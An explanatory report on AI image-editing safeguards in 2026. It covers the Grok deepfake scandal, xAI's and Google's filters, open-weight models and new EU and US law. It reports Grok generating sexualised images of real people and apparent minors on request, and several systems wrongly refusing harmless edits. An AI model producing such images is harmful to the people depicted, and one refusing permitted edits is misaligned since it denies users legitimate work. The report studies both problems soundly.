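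### The limits of January 2026

At first, Musk proposed punishing users rather than blocking their requests. On 3 January, he wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. Social networks usually handle posts this way, but punishing users afterward can't prevent a picture from appearing, and the followers of the woman pictured may see it before X acts.

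Some news reports quoted apologies from Grok. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports that the chatbot wrote one widely shared apology, for a picture of two girls aged about 12 to 16, at a user's request. xAI had issued no such statement. The apology, like a chatbot's explanation of a refusal, was weak evidence of what had gone wrong inside the company. The pictures were clearer evidence, and Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) noted that they appeared to break xAI's own policy.

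On 9 January, xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The limit covered every kind of edit, so non-subscribers could no longer even brighten a photo of a birthday cake, while subscribers could still request images of people in bikinis. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all afterwards, and concluded that X had "monetized the restriction".

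The more targeted measure came on 14 January. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the announcement that the Grok account would no longer allow "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The rule applied to all X users, including subscribers.

The wording could mean that Grok would not put people in revealing clothing, which is how *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes it. Read literally, it could also cover any edit of a photo in which someone already wears a bikini. Under that broader reading, Grok would refuse to straighten the horizon in a woman's photo of herself in a bikini at the beach.

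xAI treated pictures made from text differently. It blocked images of real people in bikinis or similar clothing only in places where such images are illegal. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) stressed this limitation. Under a location-based limit, two people can send Grok the same request on the same day and get different answers because they live in different countries.

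The restrictions sharply reduced the share of Grok images on X that showed people in minimal clothing. AI Forensics reports that this share fell from about half of the images it sampled in late December to below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. New checks are a more likely cause than the paywall, which could have reduced the number of images but would have changed the share only if subscribers wanted different pictures from other users. xAI had probably begun to introduce the checks before it announced them.

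### Why the app and website stayed open

The January limits covered the Grok account on X, but the company's other products remained far more permissive. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that people could still make sexual content privately in Grok's app and on its website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reported that the app was still undressing real people. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority involved nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of politicians and pictures of people who may have been minors. These conversations can't show what share of private use was sexual, because outsiders can't randomly sample private conversations.

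Part of the reason is that a provider can attach a check either to the model, where it applies everywhere, or to one product that uses the model. A check in the part of X that handles @Grok replies doesn't cover requests sent through the app. Similarly, the blocks in Alibaba's Qwen editor came from the company's service, not from the model.

The law also put more pressure on X than on the Grok app. *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), by the UK regulator Ofcom, explains that the act generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless users can share it with each other through the service or it is pornographic. For pornography, the main duty is to check users' ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. AI Forensics said the EU's Digital Services Act had a similar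 gap, covering X but not Grok's app and website.

Vergnolle disagrees about the EU. She cites corporate law and the technical links between the products to argue that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it in the risk assessments that the DSA requires. X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports, and in one of them it rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item".

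Public visibility may have mattered as much as the law. Journalists and researchers could count the pictures on X and show them to regulators, and victims saw them under their own posts. When someone makes a fake in the Grok app instead, the person depicted may not see it for months, if ever.

### What Grok still produced on X

After the restrictions, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok on X, dating from 19 February to 27 March 2026. Of these, 51,477 contained an image Grok had generated. They used an AI model, Qwen3.5, to classify whether the user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and whether Grok had produced one. Human annotators then checked the model's classifications.

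They estimate that about 3 percent of the image conversations, or roughly 1,500, led to a sexualised picture made without consent. Qwen3.5, a large model, had flagged 2,643 without human help. About four in ten of those flags seem to have been wrong, even though the model had the original photo, the request and the result.

The 3 percent can't be compared directly with the 41 to 85 percent from the earlier counts, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition. But their data suggest that image generation had become a smaller part of Grok's public use. In the conversations they collected, 2.5 percent contained a generated image, whereas Bouchaud found in late December that at least a quarter of posts mentioning Grok asked for one.

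Of the abusive conversations, 60.4 percent involved making someone's clothing more revealing and 42.2 percent involved removing clothes or increasing nudity, but only 5.2 percent involved swapping an outfit for swimwear. xAI had named bikinis in its January announcement, and Conger and colleagues had noticed that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis while still producing other tight or revealing outfits. The rule seems to have reduced bikini images much more than the wider abuse.

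Private individuals made up 22.7 percent of the people targeted, so protecting only famous people would have left out many victims. Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that check the whole conversation, because the latest message may look harmless on its own.

### Complaints about "Content Moderated"

Grok's users have also complained that it is too strict. In October 2025 and again in April 2026, people reported that harmless edits produced only the message "Content Moderated". Some of this blocking reportedly eased around 1 May.

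The October complaints came more than two months before the scandal, so the January restrictions can't have caused them. If the complaints are accurate, Grok was blocking some innocent pictures while it also had a mode for nudity. The two are compatible because a tool that allows nudity needs some way to detect children and real people, and a crude detector will mistake some young-looking adults for children and some realistic faces for real people.

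The evidence for all this is weak. User complaints can't show how often Grok refuses requests, and its reputation for sexual content attracts users who have a reason to describe sexual requests as harmless. The block message doesn't show whether the uploaded photo or the finished image triggered it. The change around 1 May could reflect a new threshold, a bug fix or a different mix of requests.

A justified clampdown could become too strict later if violations fell but the threshold for refusing edits stayed the same. Suppose that half of all edit requests were violations during the surge, and that a classifier score of 0.8 then meant a 50 percent chance of a violation. If violations later fell to 3 percent of requests, the same score would mean only a 3 percent chance. A provider that kept its January threshold would then refuse many edits that were very likely innocent. xAI has published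 no thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

Grok could also be too permissive and too strict at the same time. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) summarised a WIRED investigation that found explicit deepfakes still on Grok's platform, even though xAI had tightened its filters and users were complaining about the filters. Hosting pictures is a separate problem from making them, because a stricter check on new requests doesn't remove deepfakes already online.

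Nasery and colleagues tested Grok Imagine in June, after the reported easing, and their results suggested that it refuses few ordinary edits. The April complaints could therefore still have been right when people made them.

### The rules and investigations in late 2026

xAI has since closed the gap in its written policy. The version in force since 14 August 2026, in which the company calls itself SpaceXSI (2026), prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering their image to show them in an intimate or sexual context. The clause is slightly older than that version, because ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026), a record kept by a service that tracks companies' terms, shows it in a copy from 12 July.

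In May, xAI had also published *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), which explains how people can have such pictures removed from Grok. The Take It Down Act, a US law, had given platforms until that month to set up a removal process.

The August policy also forbids deceptive impersonation and showing someone in a defamatory way or a false light, which would cover a realistic fake of a neighbour in handcuffs. Unlike OpenAI's policy, it doesn't require explicit consent for every edit of a real person. It plainly allows brightening a wedding photo, so Grok is over-refusing if it declines that edit, even on a literal reading of the rules.

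Grok's limits are still inconsistent. In the Guardian's October test, it would not remove an AI-generated woman's dress but offered to replace it with underwear. Its caution about sexual edits also doesn't extend to every subject. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image generators on 669 text prompts for pictures that could help someone cause harm, such as forged records. Grok Imagine Image 2.0 refused seven of them, or 1.05 percent. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 had the highest refusal rate of the 11, at only 5.38 percent, so all the models tested were lenient about such requests.

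Governments responded quickly but have been much slower to reach decisions. French authorities began investigating xAI on 2 January. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, which stopped harmless edits there along with abusive ones. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January.

In the UK, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) has been open since 12 January. In October, Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties to protect people from illegal content and had not yet issued a provisional finding. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February, the UK's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation into X and xAI, which includes whether Grok had adequate safeguards against harmful edits.

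The European Commission opened its case against X on 26 January and had not decided it by 3 December. An EU ban on AI tools for making fake nudes took effect that week. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another law when it had yet to enforce its existing one.

### A low threshold or missing checks?

xAI deliberately built and promoted a mode for adult content, so Grok was working as intended when it generated nude pictures of invented adults.

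For real people and children, the record from X looks more like missing or ineffective checks than a lenient threshold. Bouchaud found that Grok carried out even a graphic sexual request about a girl who appeared to be a teenager, in the same thread as milder ones. Users didn't have to trick it. With a lenient threshold, Grok should have allowed borderline requests but blocked the most blatant ones. xAI's policy had banned sexualising children all along, so the company can't have meant its rules to allow such pictures.

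Limited staffing may help explain the failure. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle. She contrasts that with an outside estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of the year.

But checks can also be missing by choice. The share of Grok's sampled images on X that showed minimally dressed people fell from about half to less than a tenth in roughly two weeks, so xAI could restrict such images once it decided to. Vergnolle concludes that the company removed its guardrails or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". The speed of the fix supports her view that the problem was avoidable, though it doesn't establish the motive. Internal records could show which checks ran on X that December and who decided on them, and the European Commission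 has ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

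## Google, other providers and models run at home

OpenAI lets developers who build on its image models choose between two levels of filtering. Google offers developers more choices, but it also runs filters that they can't change.

### What developers can adjust

Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to filtering in its Gemini API, lists five categories that developers can adjust: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around the filters). The API rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the developer chooses one of four settings for each category:

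- "Block most" stops content with a low, medium or high probability.
- "Block some" stops content with a medium or high probability.
- "Block few" stops only content with a high probability.
- "Off" switches the filter off.

For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the default setting is "Off" because Google considers the models themselves safe enough for most uses. Its older Imagen models defaulted to the medium level, formerly called "block some", according to Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*. Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference* warned that all Imagen models would shut down as early as June 2026 and directed developers to Gemini's image models. A developer who switched without changing any settings may therefore have gone from medium filtering to no filtering of this kind.

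Google's policy for image generation, as summarised by Google Cloud, forbids sexually explicit pictures whatever filter setting the developer chooses. Switching off a filter only stops that particular filter from blocking them.

The thresholds in the Gemini API are based on the probability that content is unsafe, regardless of its severity. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up," although a developer might consider the second sentence worse. Similarly, a lingerie advert could score higher for sexual content than a dim photo taken secretly through a bedroom window. By Elkan's rule, the secret photo should have a lower threshold because missing it does more harm, but the developer can set only one threshold for the whole category.

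Google's cloud platform for businesses can block a response for its severity as well as its probability of being harmful. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers text models, the default method blocks a response if either rating reaches the threshold. One of Google's sample responses is rated "negligible" for probability of hate speech (0.11) but "low" for severity (0.28), and a "low" rating is enough for the strictest setting to block it. At any given threshold, this method blocks everything that a filter based on probability alone would block, and sometimes more. The additional blocks are most likely to affect harmless content on a grave subject.

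### Blocks that stay on

The Gemini API always blocks what Google calls "core harms", such as content that endangers children. It returns the code "prohibited_content" when it rejects a request as prohibited content, and "safety" when an ordinary safety filter blocks one. On the business platform, Google describes prohibited content as "usually CSAM" and lists another fixed filter for sensitive personal information. The default protections there also cover copyrighted content.

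A block with this label therefore comes close to an accusation of a serious crime, yet some users who receive it seem to have done nothing wrong. In *Gemini Image API PROHIBITED CONTENT While working in chat*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user supplied two photos of a breathing belt and asked for a picture of a person in their early thirties wearing it over a T-shirt on a train. The API blocked many of these requests as prohibited content, but the chat version produced the picture every time. Another user reported the same label on 30 percent of images for software adverts. Nothing in the belt prompt suggests child abuse, so these blocks look like false positives, though the code doesn't show what triggered the filter.

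Fixed filters and the model's own refusals may also explain the results of outside tests. Yang and colleagues left every system at its default settings, and Gemini 2.5's adjustable filters are off by default. If that was already true of the image model they tested, those filters caused none of Gemini's refusals, so a developer could not have reduced them by changing a threshold. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, forum user TKR_Josh reports that with every adjustable filter off, the model still answered some image requests with stock phrases such as "Sorry, I am unable to help you with that."

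Google Cloud says that when the model itself refuses a request, it usually returns a sentence of text with the code "STOP", the same code as for a response that ended normally. An app that checks only the code would record a success and show its user no picture.

### Settings for people, celebrities and children

Google's *Vertex AI V1 API*, a reference for its cloud platform, lists a setting that lets developers allow images of people of all ages, only adults, or no people at all. If the developer doesn't choose, the choice is left to the model. A separate setting controls images of "prominent people" (Google's term for celebrities) and allows them by default. The general setting takes precedence, so a developer who blocks all images of people can't make an exception for celebrities.

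Google describes both settings as controls on generating people, but they probably affect edits too, because an editor redraws everyone in the photo. If Google's system mistakes a young-looking woman for a child, an app that allows only adults will refuse to edit her photo, while an app that allows all ages could accept it.

Celebrity checks can also be wrong. In the forum thread *Nano Banana Pro*, named after one of Google's Gemini image models, a user complained that the model blocked its own images because it mistook the person in them for a celebrity.

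Google's rules on children's photos differ between its products. In *Content policy clarification*, a developer who wanted to sell superhero portraits reported that all 24 requests they sent to the image API with photos of their own children succeeded. The API therefore seems to have had no general ban on editing children's photos, whereas OpenAI had one in 2025. But with only 24 attempts, the true refusal rate could plausibly be as high as 12 percent. The drawings were also deliberately unrealistic, so the result is weak evidence about whether the API would retouch a school photo.

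Google's video generator, Veo, is stricter. It rejects requests to depict children unless the developer has chosen the setting that allows people of all ages and Google has put the project on an approved list. Google Cloud also mentions such a list in its error codes for images, so some image projects may face the same condition.

According to Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, people under 18 can't edit images in the consumer Gemini app, so a 17-year-old can't use it even to brighten a picture of a sunset.

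If one of Google's AI tools makes a picture that breaks the rules, people whose likeness appears in it can complain to Google. They have to file a separate report to request the picture's removal.

### Did Google tighten its filters in 2026?

The anonymous website The AI Downside reported in September that an update released around 26 August had made the Gemini app much stricter (*Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts*, 2026). In the article, users complained that the app refused to write fiction and treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's rating in Google's Play Store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

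According to the article, Google announced no change to its filters, and the release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Most of the complaints are about text, and the only one about images is that explicit cartoons get through. The article dates that complaint both to 9 August, before the update, and to 9 September, the day after the article appeared. The reports are reasonable evidence that many users disliked the app after the update, but they don't show that Google refused more photo edits.

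Complaints about pictures had begun months earlier. In the *Nano Banana Pro* thread, a lingerie and sleepwear seller wrote that Google's filters had started to reject ordinary product images around 20 January. Other users had trouble with swimwear, and one said the filters had blocked a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, someone building a virtual try-on tool that edits customers' own photos wrote that it worked for office wear and hiking clothes but often failed for sleepwear and beachwear.

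A user in that thread guessed that the Grok scandal had frightened Google. The timing fits, since xAI had announced restrictions on 14 January, but Google gave no explanation in either thread. Google would have had good reason to be cautious about such edits anyway, because it can't tell whether the person in the photo agreed to them.

The adjustable filters are unlikely to cause a sudden change. For text models, Google doesn't update those filters after it releases a version. If the same is true of image models, any change within one version must have come from a fixed filter or some other part of the service. The sellers blamed a filter called "IMAGE_SAFETY", a code Google Cloud uses when it blocks a response, not a prompt. If they received that code, the finished picture triggered the block, and rewording the request would have helped only if it changed the picture.

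Some apparent policy changes may be temporary faults. The user who complained in *Zero-Tolerance Policy on Photos Causes Silent Failure and Customer Churn* later wrote that Gemini had stopped accepting photos of faces during what seemed to be a 48-hour update.

### The same model from another company

A company that hosts someone else's model can add its own checks. For example, Surya's forum post *Assistance Required* (2026) describes edits that worked on Microsoft Azure's test page but not through its API. A Microsoft moderator replied that the test page might modify prompts or relax some safeguards, whereas the API applies its filters strictly to the request as written.

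The moderator listed edits of faces and changes to someone's appearance, identity or body as common reasons for a refusal. This was general advice and did not explain why the request was blocked. If it is accurate, Azure is more likely to refuse edits to portraits than to most other images, even though OpenAI advertises its models for editing pictures of people.

Black Forest Labs let developers choose how strictly to filter FLUX1.1 Pro, the model that the *OVERT* researchers tested at its strictest level.

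### When the model runs on the user's own computer

The developers of an open-weight model publish the trained model for anyone to download. When someone runs it at home, the photo and the instruction stay on their computer, so no provider sees them. Nothing checks the photo, the instruction or the result unless the user installs a program that does.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes with a CLIP-distance filter that blacks out pictures it classifies as sexual. The filter is separate from the generator, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Alibaba's Qwen model completed every request when Yang and colleagues ran it on their own hardware, while Alibaba's online service blocked some of the same requests.

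A family that edits its photos with a model run at home will not have a beach picture refused by mistake, and it doesn't have to send pictures of its children to a company. But the family needs a computer with a powerful graphics processor and enough technical skill to set up the model.

Someone who wants to make fake nudes of a colleague gets the same privacy. No company can ban the person, record the request or compare the photo with a list of known abuse images. Laws against CSAM still apply, but the police have no report from a provider to start from. Other companies may detect the picture if the person later posts it online.

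An unfiltered model can also be limited by its training. If its developers removed nude photos from the training data, for example, it may draw naked bodies badly. This is a weaker barrier than a provider's filter, because people who download the model can train it further on pictures they choose.

A provider can change a hosted model's checks at any time, as xAI did with Grok in January 2026, because every request passes through the provider's computers. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but that doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. A swimwear seller who runs a local model therefore won't suddenly find that it refuses edits it used to make.

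When someone uses an open-weight model through a website instead of running it at home, the website's operator receives the photo and can add any filters it likes, as Alibaba did with Qwen.

### The providers compared

The table compares written rules and settings. It doesn't show how reliably each company enforces them.

| System | Who can adjust strictness | What is fixed | Real people | Minors | Published refusal rate for harmless edits |
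|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developers, with "auto" or "low" | The content policy applies at both settings | Edits require explicit consent on paper | No sexualising, exploiting or body-shaming | None; 2025 figures cover text prompts |
| xAI (Grok) | Users, with the "spicy" mode launched in 2025 | Bans on undressing real people and sexualising children | No undressing, deceptive impersonation or defamatory pictures | No sexualising | None known |
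| Google (Gemini) | Developers, in five categories and for images of people | Child-safety and other prohibited-content blocks | No intimate images without consent, no harassment; celebrities allowed by default | No sexual abuse or exploitation; developers can exclude children | None known |
| Qwen at home | The person running it | No outside check | Only the law and the model's licence | Only the law and the model's licence | No provider to publish one; 0 refusals in 5,940 requests in an outside test |
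| Stable Diffusion 1.5 at home | The person running it | No outside check; the included filter is optional | Only the law and the model's licence | The optional filter is stricter if a picture resembles a child | No provider to publish one |

A single ranking of the providers in this table from strict to lax would be misleading. OpenAI has the strictest written rule about real people, since it alone requires explicit consent for every edit. But in EditSafetyBench, its model refused fewer harmless edits of everyday photos than Gemini did, even though Google's adjustable filters are off by default.

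How providers rank by strictness can also depend on which app, website or API is used. In late January 2026, Grok was much stricter on X than in its own app. OpenAI's web version was stricter than its API in some tests, but some developers reported the opposite.

The subject of the picture matters just as much. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Gemini was much stricter than OpenAI's model about unsafe political images but more lenient about unsafe sexual ones, allowing 24.4 percent of edits to them, compared with 14.8 percent for OpenAI's model. In a test of only these two kinds of image, OpenAI's model would be stricter overall only if more than about 79 percent of the images were sexual.

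## Whether refusing harmless edits is justified

Every provider that runs safety checks refuses some harmless edits. The usual defence of this has three premises:

1. A missed abusive edit does grave and lasting harm.
2. A refused harmless edit costs the user little.
3. The system can't reliably tell abusive edits from harmless ones.

If all of these are true, the provider should refuse when in doubt, as Elkan's rule implies. The argument also has the unstated assumption that refusing an abusive edit prevents the abuse and doesn't just send the abuser to another tool.

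### How much harm a missed edit does

The harm from sexual deepfakes is well established. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans AI tools for making them, cites "serious lasting psychological and other harms". The damage can last because copies spread and traces remain. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to such material. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the parliament. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual pictures online at the time, but 26 members still appeared in search results for sites that had gone offline.

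Wrongly allowing a brightness change usually does no harm. The EU ban even exempts edits to existing intimate pictures if they change only the background, contrast or brightness, because such edits don't expose anyone further. The harm of deepfakes is therefore a good reason to be strict about edits that undress people, but not about every photo with people in it.

Small edits can still help an abuser, for example by making a secretly taken nude clearer before he posts it. In their benchmark, Yang and colleagues count refusing a neutral edit of an unsafe image as a success, partly because the refusal avoids helping the image spread. That is a fair reason to refuse when the uploaded image looks like abuse, but it doesn't apply to a photo of a family in swimwear.

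### What a wrongful refusal costs

A single refusal is usually a minor inconvenience. Any phone can brighten a photo, although replacing a background in a conventional editor takes more time and skill. Across many users, the lost time adds up. OpenAI's 2025 error rate implies roughly 28 million wrongful refusals a week. If each one wasted two minutes, users would lose about 930,000 hours a week.

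That total leaves out the abuse that the refusals prevent, so it doesn't show that strictness is wrong. A better measure is the number of harmless edits blocked per violation prevented. In the invented example of three thresholds, the strictest setting blocked about 357 extra harmless edits for each extra violation it stopped. At two minutes each, that is about 12 hours of other people's time. Most people would probably accept that loss of time to prevent a fake nude of a student, but not to prevent a slightly too gory Halloween picture.

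Some philosophers hold that no number of small annoyances can outweigh a serious injury to one person. This view supports strictness about the worst abuse but gives no reason to be strict about minor violations.

More importantly, these refusals fall repeatedly on the same people, so the burden on them isn't small. They include women whose ordinary photos score higher for nudity, adults who look young, nursing mothers and people who sell swimwear. A few users also lose much more than two minutes, since a false CSAM flag can lead to a lost account and a report to the authorities.

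Refusals also affect people who are trying to reduce harm. In EditSafetyBench, Google's and OpenAI's models refused about one in five requests to blur or soften unsafe pictures. A man who wants to hide the worst of his injuries before sending a photo to his family, for example, might have to send the original.

Women are the main victims of deepfakes, so they benefit most from strict nudity filters, but that doesn't justify a filter that flags women more often than men for equally innocent photos. Tests by Leu and colleagues showed that a large gap between women and men isn't inevitable. Providers may also underestimate the harm refusals do because, as Jang argued, nobody sees the pictures that a refusal prevents.

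### Telling harmless edits from abusive ones

The case for refusing when in doubt would be much weaker if a system could not tell harmless edits from abusive ones at all. A stricter threshold would then block the same share of both, so with one abusive request in 1,000, it would refuse 999 harmless edits for each abusive one. Strictness is worthwhile only to the extent that the checks can distinguish the two, or if the abuse is severe enough to justify refusing that many harmless edits.

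For some subjects, the checks barely distinguish safe images from unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's model allowed 65.9 percent of edits to safe images in the hate category and 68.1 percent of edits to unsafe ones. Until the provider has a better check, greater strictness about images in this category would mostly burden harmless users. The model was far better at distinguishing safe sexual images from unsafe ones.

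Judging the photo and the instruction together should help. The researchers suggest combining an image filter that can follow different policies with a check on what the edit is for, so a system could allow edits that reduce harm and block those that increase it.

The EU's exemption suggests another approach, which is to compare the edited picture with the upload and block the edit if it leaves someone more exposed. A brightened photo of a family in swimwear would pass because everyone is still wearing the same clothes. A nudity score for the upload alone can't show whether an edit exposes anyone more. OpenAI's combined check may do something similar, but the company hasn't published the check's error rate.

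No such check can detect consent, so the shop owner and the former boyfriend who both ask to put a woman in a swimsuit must still get the same answer. Refusing both is reasonable if the harm to a woman who never agreed is serious enough. Other edits, such as brightening the same photo, are harmless whoever asks for them, so uncertainty about consent is no reason to refuse them.

### Do refusals just move abuse elsewhere?

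An abuser whom ChatGPT refuses can go to a nudify site or run an unfiltered open-weight model at home. Shultz and colleagues report that most of the harm they studied is on small, often offshore websites. They found 22 members of the European Parliament on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudify tool next to the politician's biography or portrait.

Even teenagers find tools for making fake explicit images. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) describes a case from October 2023 in which classmates used them on public social media photos of two high school students. If abusers can always get such images elsewhere, refusals by the large providers burden honest users without protecting anyone.

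The Grok scandal is the best evidence against that conclusion. Nudify sites already existed, but Grok's account on X posted far more sexualised images per hour than the other leading websites for them. Most of these images therefore probably appeared only because Grok made them easy to create. The comparison is inexact because many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis rather than naked, but the difference is very large. The share of such images on X also fell sharply after xAI introduced its limits.

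Neither comparison measures how many people moved to other tools. Grok's own app remained open, so some of them could switch to that. A fair test would count new images on nudify sites before and after the January limits.

Refusals still prevent some harm when only some of the refused abusers make the picture elsewhere. If half of them did, each refusal would prevent half as much harm on average, and a threshold of 1 percent under Elkan's rule would rise to about 2 percent. Refusals also send honest users to other tools. A family that can't edit its beach photo in ChatGPT may upload it to an unknown website that protects its privacy less well.

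### How the law changes the costs

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery", which is an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. If the person shown is an adult, publishing the image is a crime only if they didn't consent to publication and the publisher intended or caused harm, among other conditions. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime.

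These offences cover publishing and threats, but not making the picture. Someone who creates a fake nude of a neighbour and keeps it to himself doesn't commit them, though he may break other laws. The law firm Latham & Watkins interprets the criminal provisions as aimed at the people who post such images, not at the platforms (*President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law*, 2025).

Platforms have a separate duty to remove an intimate image published without consent, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Nelson Mullins (2025), another law firm, explains that the duty applies to public services that mainly provide a forum for users' content. A social network such as X fits that description, but a photo editor that shows the result only to the user probably doesn't.

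The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026, after reminding 15 large companies of it. The FTC (2026) later warned 12 companies with nudify tools that they appeared to have no process for removing images from their platforms. Each violation could cost these companies up to $53,088. So the removal duty can affect companies that generate images, but only through the images people can find on their sites.

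The act also protects platforms from liability if they remove a lawful picture in good faith. A platform therefore risks more by leaving up an unlawful picture than by removing a lawful one, which encourages it to remove pictures when in doubt. Miers calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship". The incentive she objects to is real, but it concerns posts that someone has asked a platform to remove, so it doesn't explain why an editor would refuse to brighten a private photo.

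Shultz and colleagues report that the UK now also requires removal within 48 hours, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. They recommend that the EU adopt a British-style "failure to prevent" liability for companies whose services support the abuse, such as app stores, payment providers and website hosts. This would make it harder for abusers to switch to small offshore sites.

The EU has gone further than the US act by regulating the generators themselves. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned systems that create or alter realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate CSAM. For companies that offer an AI system, the ban applies in two cases:

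- The company intends the system to make such images.
- Such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the company lacks adequate safeguards against them.

A general image editor could fall under the second case. The European Union lists refusal training, content filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards, and expects them to match the state of the art. Businesses that use someone else's system break the ban only if they use it to make the forbidden material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

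The ban is much narrower than many safety filters. It doesn't cover cartoons, clothing try-on apps that expose no intimate parts, or partial nudity in which those parts stay covered, so many of the bikini pictures Grok posted in January would probably fall outside it. A provider can't use this ban to justify refusing to change the background of a beach photo.

The EU ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent may still make providers more cautious, because they risk large fines for missed violations, while it sets none for wrongful refusals. How cautious they become depends largely on which safeguards regulators accept as adequate. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the European Commission is accepting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

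### Changing the picture instead of refusing

The thinking mode of Images 2.0 turns many violating requests into acceptable pictures. In OpenAI's April test, it was about as safe overall as standard mode but needed far fewer blocks. The checks caught violating pictures in 5.8 percent of attempts in thinking mode, compared with 21.1 percent in standard mode.

OpenAI didn't report how closely the altered pictures matched the requests, or how often the model altered pictures when the request was harmless. In photo editing, an unannounced change can be worse than a refusal. A man restoring his grandmother's portrait, for example, might not notice that the system had raised her neckline. A short note explaining the change would let him decide whether to keep the picture.

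A system can also repair a picture after generating it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeEditor*, trained a model to examine an AI-generated image, explain what is wrong with it and redraw it. Their main test allowed up to three rounds. In one training example, a nude figure is fully clothed after two rounds.

With Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeEditor raised the share of safe pictures from 85.3 to 94.4 percent. The pictures matched the prompts almost as well as before, with a CLIP score of 32.55 compared with 33.57. PromptGuard, which intervenes at the prompt stage, raised the share of safe pictures to 96.9 percent, but they matched the prompts much less closely, with a CLIP score of 25.06.

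SafeEditor also seems to refuse very little. Its false-positive rate on the *OVERT* prompts was 0.13 percent, compared with 0.83 to 31.4 percent for four filters. But Zhang and colleagues counted a picture as rejected only if SafeEditor still hadn't accepted it after three rounds, so needlessly redrawing a harmless picture and then accepting the result didn't count as an error.

The study also didn't test uploaded photos, where redrawing could alter a real person's face. But if the generator puts a family in swimwear that nobody asked for, the system could restore their clothes from the original photo, which isn't possible with pictures made from text.

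### Filters that can follow different policies

A dermatology app needs to allow bare skin that an app for schoolchildren might block. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, trained a model to read a written policy along with the image, so that one filter could serve both apps. In one example, the model correctly allowed a museum photo of a revolver under a policy that permitted historical displays, while an older filter blocked it.

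On *UnsafeBench*, their full model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 72.2 out of 100, compared with 41.7 for the model they started from. On a test with five policies, from very permissive to very strict, their best version scored only 49.4, compared with 48.7 for the original model. Their training made the model much better at recognising unsafe images, but hardly better at adapting to a new policy.

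*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability more directly. It paired 265 images with an average of 7.55 policy prompts each, and almost every image was acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. A model earns credit on the policy-shift score only if it changes its answer correctly when the policy changes.

| Model | Policy-shift score | Accuracy | Time per decision |
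|---|---|---|---|
| Piao and colleagues' model | 4.0 | 53.4% | 0.15 seconds |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 67.8% | 1.04 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6 | 74.2% | 5.96 seconds |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 72.1 | 78.1% | 0.16 seconds |
| Humans | Not reported | 89.0% | Not reported |

PolicyShiftGuard was fast and the most accurate model tested, but its accuracy fell from 86.3 percent on familiar kinds of policy to 69.9 percent on new ones. A 30 percent error rate is far too high for a filter that makes the final decision alone, although the benchmark consists of images chosen to be close to policy boundaries. The newest general models, which the study didn't include, may do better.

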